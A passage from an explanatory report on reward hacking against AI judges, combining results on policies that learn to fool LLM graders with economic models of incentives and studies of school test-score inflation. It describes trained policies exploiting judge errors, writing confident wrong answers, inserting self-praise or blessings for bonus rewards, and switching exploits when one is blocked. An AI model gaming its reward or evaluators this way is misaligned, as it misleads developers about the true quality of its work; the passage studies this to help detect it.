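Rejected exploits matter too, because they push the policy the other way. On average, sampling a pattern makes it more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in the group. The average push is proportional to

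(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time does far better than the average answer on hard problems but no better on easy ones, where its rewards and penalties roughly cancel. Multiplying a pattern's average net reward by its propensity gives a score that also ranked the first exploited pattern top in all 12 runs. This score explained the quiet runs on easy problems better than exposure did. However, the hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

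### Blocking a pattern

A developer who knows about an exploit might block it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected every answer of one kind. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the policy exploited the same pattern as it had without the rule.

In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited, but the policy switched to another. Exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

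Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. The researchers had picked runs where the two predictions disagreed, so this comparison exaggerates how often the false-positive rate fails. In the run where exposure was wrong, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for all of the starting policy's answers. Each sample of the pattern therefore reinforced it only slightly. It stayed rare, and the policy exploited the third-ranked pattern instead.

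Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In six of the study's runs, a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once one exploit fills most of a group, the group's average rises to that exploit's acceptance rate. Another pattern can then gain only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still samples it. Propensity therefore matters most at the start of training, and the false-positive rate matters more later.

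The weaknesses vary widely between judges. One 2026 model with 35 billion parameters accepted a meaningless symbol as the answer to 85% of problems but rejected nearly everything else. Another, with 27 billion parameters, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. All the evidence about training comes from one small policy and 14 known kinds of exploit. A larger policy may find others, and an audit of known patterns would miss them.

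### Ordinary wrong answers

Training can also teach a policy to exploit a judge when no tricks have been planted. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* covers 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters and solved school maths problems. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and the reward was the judge's calibrated confidence that the final answer was correct.

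These policies learned to write fluent, confident solutions that were wrong. An AI agent classified the first error in 220 wrong answers that a judge had accepted. The policy had set up the problem wrongly in 127, made an arithmetic slip in 54, and misread a quantity in 28. One accepted solution was correct until the final addition.

The exposure account may explain why no unusual exploit was needed. At the start of training, about three-quarters of the smaller policy's sampled answers were wrong, and the 3-billion-parameter judge rated about 27% of those wrong answers highly enough to count as accepted. With 64 answers per step, that is about 13 accepted wrong answers per step. The comparison is rough because the judge gave graded rewards here instead of a pass or a fail.

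The table shows the smaller policy's results on 200 held-out problems. Discrimination is the probability that the judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one at the start of training. Depth is how far the judge's false-positive rate had moved from its starting value towards 100% by steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Discrimination | Answers accepted, start and step 150 | Answers correct, start and step 150 | Depth |
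|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 60%, 88% | 33%, 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 59%, 94% | 33%, 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 60%, 91% | 33%, 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.76 | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% | 0.98 |

The share of accepted answers rose in every combination where the study recorded it. Accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than about four percentage points on average in any of the 12 combinations, which is close to the measurement error. The study therefore found no clear rise in accuracy, whereas in the experiments by Gao and colleagues quality rose before it fell.

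The accuracy of the sampled training answers rose at first in 11 of the 12 combinations, so a developer watching only the training data would have seen a more encouraging result. Checks on four of these combinations showed that the policy had mostly become more consistent. Its random samples had moved closer to the answers it already gave the highest probability, but the accuracy of those answers had barely changed. With the larger policy and the 3B judge, for example, sampled accuracy rose by 23 points, while the accuracy of the most probable answers rose by only 3.5, which could be due to chance.

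A control experiment tested whether accuracy stayed flat because the training recipe was too short or too weak to teach the policies anything. It rewarded correct answers directly, using the answer key. The larger policy then improved by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller policy improved by 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9). Because that interval includes zero, the smaller policy's flat accuracy under the judges could be due to a poor reward, the limits of the recipe, or both.

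### The judge's skill and its lead over the policy

Judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start were exploited less deeply. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between initial discrimination and final exploitation depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge was exploited less deeply. Size predicted depth poorly across families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

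A rival explanation is that the outcome depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Two comparisons were planned in advance to test this, and both gave evidence against it. The gap was larger between the 3B judge and the smaller policy than between the 7B judge and the larger policy, so if this explanation were right, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, the policy fooled it 2.6 times sooner by one threshold and 3.5 times sooner by another.

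Twelve combinations are too few to settle the question. The study measures the gap as the difference between the judge's discrimination and the policy's accuracy, both on a logarithmic scale. Because there were only two policies, accuracy takes only two values, and the gap closely tracks discrimination. Depth correlated more strongly with discrimination than with the gap, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Neither measure's correlation with the pace of exploitation was clearly different from zero. The combinations also share judges and policies, so the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest.

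Only one judge was smaller than the policy it graded. It came from a different model family and solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the results provide little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policies they grade.

### Accuracy on fixed examples

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that choosing the most accurate judge on a fixed set of examples can pick the worse judge to train against. A developer might choose this way in the belief that better discrimination protects a judge.

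The study compared two ways of building a judge for creative writing. An answer-only judge names the better of two stories immediately and learns by imitating labelled verdicts. A thinking judge writes out its reasoning first and is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it when its verdict matches the label. The judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator supplied the labels. On fixed pairs of stories written by people, the thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size.

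The researchers then used the judges to train policies on preference pairs. At each step the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt and the judge chose between them. The gold evaluator compared the resulting policies. Those trained against answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of the eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. Only five of the eight differences were clearly larger than the ratings' uncertainty, which does not include variation between training runs.

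The same mismatch appeared between two versions of a single thinking judge. The judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 79.2% of fixed pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better.

In one run against a fully trained thinking judge, the judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The sizes of these changes can't be compared because the two ratings are on different scales.

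Raychev and colleagues suggest a reason they did not test. Accuracy on a fixed set counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes change the policy's weights much more than others. During training, the judge also scores stories from a changing policy, so it may be very accurate on human stories and poor on the ones its scores have encouraged.

All of these comparisons depend on the gold evaluator, and the researchers warn against reading them as a ranking of how people would judge the writing. The gold evaluator was trained on votes on stories posted to Reddit and agreed with 79% of the votes in a held-out sample, but that figure does not show how well it judges stories from an optimised policy. The evaluator is also an answer-only model from the same family as the judges. If it shares errors with the answer-only judges, it would count some of the inflation they produce as quality.

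In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories from a model trained with an answer-only judge had the same opening line. The researchers then asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, each with one story from training with an answer-only judge and one from training with a reasoning judge. It preferred the answer-only story in 42 pairs, too close to half to favour either type of judge. The judges differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned, so the results do not show that reasoning itself makes a judge easier to exploit.

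The maths experiments show a similar reversal. The judges Lyu and colleagues tested included a model fine-tuned to check maths answers and the original model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and the original in only one.

The exploits here were of a different kind from those behind the correlation of −0.69, which explains the apparent conflict between the two results. Where the policies learned to write plausible wrong solutions, the discrimination test used similar solutions, so it measured the relevant weakness. The planted exploits hardly ever appeared among ordinary answers, so accuracy on those answers barely reflected the judge's vulnerability to them. An accuracy test is probably informative only as far as its examples resemble what training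 will later produce.

### Rubrics

For open-ended work such as medical advice, developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each prompt. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric makes the verdict easier to inspect, but each criterion is another chance for the judge to make a mistake.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions against two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies applied the same rubrics to the policies' answers. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

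With the weaker judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On an external medical benchmark, the policy trained against the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained against the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

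The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, crediting points the answer never made, and accepting material that was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. Training made these mistakes more frequent without changing their proportions. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weaker one, in nearly the same proportions.

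Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to see why training finds one before another. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated biases by adding a fixed bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. They tested each feature on instruction-following and health questions with a 4-billion-parameter policy, and measured quality by the score without the bonus. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings.

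The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Questions | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
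| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The bonus was the same size in every case, so the differences in timing probably come from the policy. Wang and colleagues propose that when a feature tends to accompany good answers, the ordinary reward reinforces both. In terms of exposure, the policy becomes more likely to produce the feature before it has begun to exploit the bonus. Self-praise mostly accompanied failed answers, so the ordinary reward discouraged it. This is still only a correlation, based on six runs. In the two settings without exploitation, the researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced the feature at all, which would also fit the exposure account.

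After training finds an exploit, it seems to spread more slowly if it is hard for the policy to produce. When asked to, the policy produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format spread much more slowly than the others, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference to how fast it spread.

Exploitation also made the work worse. On the health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without any bonus. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered its score to 36.1.

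Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel of three models to compare a policy's answers to medical questions before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors or other faults it should avoid.

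## What decides whether a gain carries over to a second reviewer

In the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the same training was a gain under one review and a loss under another. An extension of the best-of-a-hundred model shows what determines the result when a developer only selects among finished outputs. A second model, from economics, covers the case where training changes how the agent works.

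### The two-reviewer model

Suppose the housing association's agent writes 100 reports. The AI judge scores all of them, and the association sends the highest-scoring one to the heating engineer. We assume that

judge's score = quality + shared error + judge's private error

engineer's score = quality + shared error + engineer's private error

The shared error is the same number in both scores. All the terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. Quality has a variance of 1, and the shared error and each private error have a variance of 0.5. The judge's scores then have a variance of 2, as in the one-reviewer model, and the winning report again has an expected score of about 3.55.

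That score divides in proportion to the variances. Half of it, 1.77, is quality. A quarter, 0.89, is shared error, and the last quarter is the judge's private error. The engineer's private error had no influence on which report won, so it averages zero for the winner. The expected score she gives the winner is therefore 1.77 + 0.89, or 2.66.

The engineer's review removes only the judge's private error. Her score is still 0.89 above the report's quality, and ten more reviewers with the same shared error would also give the report 2.66 on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same proportional rule to AI systems that try several changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best, and identifies the rule as the equation breeders use to predict the results of selection.

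The engineer's score rises by three-quarters as much as the judge's. When both reviewers' scores are equally spread out, as they are here, this fraction equals the correlation between their scores on ordinary reports. The association could therefore ask both reviewers to score an unselected batch and use the correlation to estimate in advance how much of a gain will carry over.

Comparing the two reviewers' scores would not give an estimate of the gain in quality. Suppose we swap two of the variances, so that the variance of quality is 0.5 and that of the shared error is 1. The reviewers' scores still have a correlation of 0.75, and the winner's expected scores are still 3.55 and 2.66, but its expected quality falls to 0.89. No comparison of the scores can distinguish these two cases. A second judge from another company may not help much either, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026)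 found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

Shared error also limits how much a panel can help. If the association picked the winner by averaging the judge's and the engineer's scores, the winner's expected quality would rise from 1.77 to 1.90. With an unlimited number of reviewers with the same shared error, it would reach 2.05, below the 2.51 that a faultless judge would achieve.

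### Why a reviewer seems worse at judging selected work

Suppose the association collects reports that all got the same score from the judge, and asks the engineer to rank them. The correlation between her scores and quality is 0.71 over ordinary reports but only 0.38 over these. She would pick the better of two ordinary reports 75% of the time, but only 62% of the time for two reports with the same judge score.

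To calculate this, we take out of each variance and covariance the part that the judge's score already predicts:

variance of quality: 1 − 1²/2 = 0.5

variance of the engineer's score: 2 − 1.5²/2 = 0.875

covariance of the two: 1 − (1.5 × 1)/2 = 0.25

The correlation is then 0.25 / √(0.5 × 0.875), or 0.38.

Part of the fall comes from the narrower range of quality. Reports with the same score from the judge differ less in quality than ordinary reports do, so the engineer has less to detect. To isolate this effect, suppose that the reviewers' errors are wholly private and each have a variance of 1. Holding the judge's score fixed then doesn't affect the engineer's errors, but it still halves the variance of quality. The correlation becomes 0.5 / √(0.5 × 1.5), or 0.58, and the engineer picks the better of two reports 70% of the time.

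The rest of the fall, from 0.58 to 0.38, comes from the shared error. One report may have earned its score through careful research and another through a confident summary, so among reports with equal scores, those with higher quality tend to have lower shared error. The correlation between quality and shared error was zero over all the reports, but among those with equal scores it is −0.58. The engineer's score adds the two together, so a better report's lower shared error tends to cancel part of its advantage in quality. Statisticians call this kind of effect collider bias.

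The engineer has not changed, so the correlation would again be 0.71 on a random batch of reports. Someone who tested her before and after the selection might conclude that she had become careless or that the agent had learned to deceive her. Rescoring a random batch would rule out carelessness. However, 0.38 is the correct measure of how useful she is for choosing among the selected reports.

The next table varies how much of the error is shared, keeping each reviewer's total error variance at 1. In every row, the judge gives the winner a score of 3.55, and the winner's quality is 1.77.

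| Variance of the shared error | Engineer's score for the winner | Inflation in the engineer's score | Correlation of her scores with quality when the judge's scores are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 2.22 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 3.10 | 1.33 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 3.37 | 1.60 | 0.16 |

When the engineer and the judge share more error, the engineer confirms more of the judge's gain and is less able to rank the reports the judge favoured.

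Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a similar fall on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. An AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over the whole benchmark, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. When the judge picked the best of four answers, the improvement over a random choice was only 21% of what perfect selection would have achieved. In a model with normal errors, that share would equal the within-prompt correlation, or 27%. Ties may explain the shortfall, since the judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs. No other reviewer had selected these answers, so the result illustrates the effect of a narrower set but provides no evidence about shared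 error.

### Which kinds of effort a review rewards

Training also changes how the agent works, so whether a gain carries over to a second reviewer depends on which kinds of effort the reward encourages. Economists have studied the same question for employees.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills, and critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests leave out. In their model, people increase each kind of effort until the pay for one more unit would only just make up for the extra effort.

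Suppose that basic skills and higher-order thinking are each worth 1 per unit of teaching effort, that a test measures basic skills perfectly, and that teachers do some teaching of higher-order thinking without a bonus. The best bonus per unit of basic skills is then 1 − k, where k measures how much the two kinds of teaching compete. It equals the rise in the marginal cost of teaching thinking caused by an extra unit of basic-skills teaching, divided by the rise caused by an extra unit of teaching thinking.

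If k is ½, the best bonus is ½. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier and k is −½, the best bonus is 1½. If an hour spent on one is an hour lost to the other, k is 1 and the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use results like this to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even where they could measure part of the work accurately. The equivalent for an AI agent would be not to optimise it against the judge at all.

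Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Gibbons's *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001) works through a simple version of the theory that concentrates on distortion. The points that a performance measure gives for each unit of each kind of effort form one vector, and the values of those units to the employer form another. If the cost of each kind of effort rises with the square of that effort, and the kinds do not affect each other's cost, the employee puts effort into each kind in proportion to its points. The angle between the two vectors then determines how much of the effort is useful.

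Suppose an agent can put effort into real work, such as checking figures, or into presentation. The judge gives 0.6 points for a unit of real work and 0.8 for a unit of presentation, so training might add 6 units of real work and 8 of presentation. The judge's score then rises by 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8, or 10 points. If true quality depends only on real work, at 1 point per unit, it rises by 6. The same calculation works for a held-out reviewer, using the points that reviewer gives for each unit.

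| Reviewer | Points for real work | Points for presentation | Angle to the judge | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge (training reviewer) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0° | +10 |
| Engineer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 16° | +9.6 |
| True quality | 1 | 0 | 53° | +6 |
| Reviewer who penalises padding | 0.8 | −0.6 | 90° | 0 |
| Reviewer who penalises it more | 0.6 | −0.8 | 106° | −2.8 |

Every vector in the table has a length of 1, so each change in score is 10 times the cosine of the angle to the judge's vector. The angle between two reviewers' vectors therefore determines how much of a gain carries over. Karwowski and colleagues used the angle between a proxy and the true reward to decide when to stop training.

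The engineer and the reviewer who penalises padding are equally close to true quality, each at an angle of 37 degrees. Like the judge, the engineer overvalues presentation, and so confirms almost the whole gain. The other reviewer undervalues it and sees no gain, although true quality improved by 6 points.

Two reviewers with opposite faults can be useful together. The judge and the reviewer in the last row both give 0.6 points for real work, while their points for presentation average zero. An agent trained against the average of their scores, at the same reward per point, would again add 6 units of real work but no presentation.

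*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows how much value is lost when a bonus rewards a distorted measure. If we ignore risk and choose the best possible bonus, the value of the work minus the cost of the effort equals what a perfect measure would achieve, multiplied by the square of the cosine of the angle between the measure and true value. The judge in the table has a cosine of 0.6, so it would achieve 0.6², or 36%, of what a perfect measure would.

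A high correlation with value does not guarantee a small angle. Gibbons gives the example of a division's earnings and its parent company's share price, which may be highly correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle. A manager paid for earnings may still neglect the long-term work that supports the share price. The scores in Landesberg's benchmark have a similar weakness, because differences between prompts raised the overall correlation without helping the judge choose between answers to the same prompt.

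Both reviewers may also ignore the same kind of effort altogether. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory of Holmstrom and Milgrom to AI agents with a fixed budget of effort. They prove that an agent which responds at least partly to its review will put too little effort into anything the review leaves out. If the held-out reviewer leaves out the same thing, its score will not show the loss.

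Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting which kinds of quality will suffer. It compares the agent's effective weight on each kind of quality with that kind's true value, and unreviewed kinds always have the lowest index. An index above 1 does not always mean too much effort, although Wang and Huang treat it as a sign of that. With a fixed budget, an agent may neglect something the review overvalues because the review overvalues something else even more.

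### When the kinds of effort affect each other

The table assumed that real work and presentation do not affect each other's cost. In practice they may compete for the same time, or one may make the other easier, as when an agent that has understood its sources can explain them more clearly. Suppose that an extra unit of one changes the marginal cost of the other by half as much as it changes its own. With the same judge, the agent's effort then divides as follows:

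| Relation between the two | Real work : presentation | Score from the reviewer at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Neither affects the other | 6 : 8 | No change |
| They compete | 2 : 5 | Falls |
| They help each other | 10 : 11 | Rises |

All three rows use the same judge and the same reviewer, who penalises padding. If the two kinds of effort compete, the agent adds so much presentation relative to real work that the reviewer's score falls. If they help each other, the extra real work more than makes up for the padding.

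Budde gives an example in which only one of two tasks is valuable but the measure rewards both equally. If work on one task doesn't affect the cost of the other, the measure achieves half of the possible surplus of value over cost. If work on each task makes the other less costly, to the extent assumed here, it achieves three-quarters. The angle between the vector of values and the vector of rewards is 45 degrees in both cases, so the angle alone doesn't determine the result. For an AI agent, we would also need to know how easily training can produce each kind of behaviour, which developers rarely know in advance.

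### Improvement and gaming

A reviewer that rewards something superficial can still improve the work, because real effort may be a good way to earn the reward. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when an evaluator can encourage the effort it wants.

In their main example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 to both. If points increase in proportion to hours spent and the two marks count equally, an hour of studying raises the final grade by 2 points, while an hour of cheating or copying raises it by 1.5. Studying is therefore the best strategy, even though cheating raises the test mark faster and copying raises the homework mark faster.

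The weights still matter, because studying is the best choice only when the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of the grade. If the test counted for 80%, an hour of cheating would add 2.4 points, while an hour of study would add 2.

Suppose instead that studying adds only 1 point to each mark. A student could replace an hour of study with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 20 minutes left. Then no choice of weights can make studying worthwhile, and neither can any more complicated grading rule in which a higher mark never lowers the grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if such a rule can encourage a given pattern of effort, some weighted sum of the marks can too.

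We can treat the student's test and homework marks as scores from two reviewers. Real work tends to raise both scores, while a trick that exploits an error only one reviewer makes raises only that reviewer's score, so rewarding both scores can make real work the better strategy. Real work loses this advantage if the trick exploits an error both reviewers make. If the student could buy answers that added 3 points an hour to both the test and the homework, studying would be the worse strategy however the two marks were weighted.

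In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) say that a rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise their true quality on average, and otherwise encourages gaming. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better programmers, or good programmers may simply be more likely to contribute. Past applicants could show the same correlation either way, but the policy would produce better programmers only if contributing improves people's skills.

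Rewarding a feature that has no effect on quality can still improve quality if the work that improves quality also makes the feature easier to produce. In the reference list example, reading more improves a report, but a longer list by itself does not. In a numerical version of an example by Miller and colleagues, the agent raises the list measure by 1 when the judge rewards only the list, and the judge's score rises by 1 whatever happens to quality. If reading makes the list easier to compile, the agent might also read more and raise quality by 0.5, but if reading and compiling compete, it might read less and lower quality by 0.5.

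Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause which, because a general method for designing such rules could be used to work out the causal structure. Scores for past reports are therefore usually not enough to show whether a criterion will help. The association would need to know what makes a report good, or try the criterion and measure its effect on true quality.

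### Where these models stop being reliable

The variances are fixed in the two-reviewer model, but in practice they depend on the work under review and the reviewer's setup. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that changing one word in the instructions turned some AI judges from too strict to far too lenient on the same 1,920 programs. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites a proof that a judge's agreement with people on one set of outputs does not establish its accuracy on another. A correlation measured before training may therefore poorly predict what the reviewers will have in common afterwards.

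The models of effort also treat a reviewer's vector as fixed, but it can change as the agent improves, since a reviewer may like a little polish and dislike a lot. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the student knows how marks depend on effort and chooses the best response. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for people misunderstanding the scoring rule or the causes behind it. An AI agent in training instead learns by trial and error which behaviours earn rewards.

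Learning matters most when some errors are much easier to exploit than others. Suppose an agent can do real work, use a trick that impresses both the judge and the engineer, or use one that fools only the judge. The judge gives 1 point per unit of any of the three, while the engineer gives 1 point per unit of the first two and nothing for the third. As before, the difficulty of each activity rises with the square of the amount the agent does, and doing more of one doesn't change the difficulty of the others.

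| Costs | Judge's gain | Engineer's gain | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cost the same | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The trick that fools only the judge costs a tenth as much | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| The trick that fools both costs a tenth as much | 12 | 11 | 1 |

The reviewers give the same points in every row, but the share of the judge's gain that carries over to the engineer ranges from 17% to 92%. The agent puts most of its effort into whichever error is easiest to exploit. A trick can also become easier with practice, so the share may change during a single training run.

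## Gains on a second test in schools and in machine learning benchmarks

The two-reviewer model predicts how much of a gain should carry over to a held-out reviewer. The oldest direct measurements of this come from schools. When a district or state rewards and penalises schools according to one test, that test is the training reviewer, and any other test pupils sit that doesn't affect those rewards and penalties is a held-out reviewer.

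### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor, urban American district that they agreed not to name. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, until 1986 and then switched to another, Test B. In 1990, the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

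The scores are in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade, and is the national midpoint for pupils who sit the test in spring. In maths, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986 and 3.7 on Test B in 1987. By 1990, the median on Test B had risen to 4.3. The median on Test C that year was 3.8, or 3.7 when scored against national norms from about the same time as Test B's.

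Most of the rise on Test B therefore seems to come from familiarity with the test. Pupils scored 3.7 on Test B in 1987, when it was new to the district, and 3.7 on Test C in 1990, after the district had dropped it. The two scales differ, so the match may be partly luck. The fall on Test C since 1986 doesn't show that pupils had learned less, because schools had probably been preparing them for that test in 1986.

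About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. In maths, their median score was at the 67th national percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C. Only five of the 36 schools did better on Test C, and five did worse by a year or more.

The reading results were less clear. Scores on Test C had again fallen by four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school scored about the same on Tests B and C. The median score on Test B had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

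Pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with the same kinds of question but different items, a few weeks after the official test. Median scores on the two tests differed by no more than one academic month, so low motivation probably doesn't explain the gap of six or seven months in maths. However, practice on the official test could have hidden some of the effect of low motivation.

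The parallel form also illustrates Lambert's distinction between overfitting and inflation. Pupils did just as well on new questions of the familiar kind, and the inflation appeared only when they took a different kind of test.

### What a second test picks up

A test can cover only a small part of a subject. Koretz, writing in Education Week (2008), compares a test to an opinion poll. The small sample does little harm when nothing depends on the result, but once scores have consequences, teachers have a reason to concentrate on the material the test covers.

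Scores can rise because pupils have learned more across the subject, or because teachers have shifted time from other material to what the test covers. Pupils may also have been coached on the format, such as how to eliminate wrong options in a multiple-choice question. According to Koretz's account in Tes, coaching inflates scores if pupils would do worse once those details of the test changed. Cheating and manipulation of which pupils sit the test can also raise scores, according to Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools*.

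In this invented example, a subject has ten equally important topics and the official test covers four of them. Better teaching adds 3 points on every topic. Teachers also move time to the four tested topics, which raises scores by 9 points on each of those and lowers them by 6 points on each of the others. Coaching adds 5 points, but only in the official test's format.

| Test | Real learning | Shifted emphasis | Coaching | Total gain |
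|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official test | +3 | +9 | +5 | +17 |
| Parallel form: same topics and format, new questions | +3 | +9 | +5 | +17 |
| Same topics, different format | +3 | +9 | 0 | +12 |
| Half the topics in common, same format | +3 | +1.5 | +5 | +9.5 |
| All ten topics, different format | +3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Only the topics that the official test omits, different format | +3 | −6 | 0 | −3 |

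Pupils' knowledge of the whole subject rises by 3 points. Only the test that covers all ten topics in a different format measures this correctly. The parallel form shows the entire gain from the first test, while the test in the last row shows a loss.

Koretz and colleagues also built a test like the one in the third row. It matched Test B in content but included open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer. These questions are harder, so the researchers used scores from pupils in two other districts to put both tests on the same scale. After this adjustment, pupils still scored seven months lower in maths on the new test than on Test B, and three months lower in reading. Since the topics were meant to match, practice with Test B's format probably explains a good part of the gap in maths.

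### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

Later studies mostly used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the second test. It is a federal test given to samples of pupils, with no consequences for them or their teachers. Koretz and Barron's 1998 RAND report, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, compared NAEP scores with scores on a demanding new state test that included written answers. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but did not rise on NAEP. Maths scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but the gain on the state test was about four times as large.

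The state's teachers had a similar impression. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores did improve later. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that the gain between 1994 and 1998 remained after a researcher adjusted for pupils whom schools had excluded from the 1998 test.

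Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared Texas pupils' gains on the state test and on NAEP, a national test, over four-year periods. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP, the gain was 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, and scores across the country rose by similar amounts. Fourth-grade maths was an exception, with Texas pupils gaining 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP, substantially more than pupils nationally but still less than on the state test.

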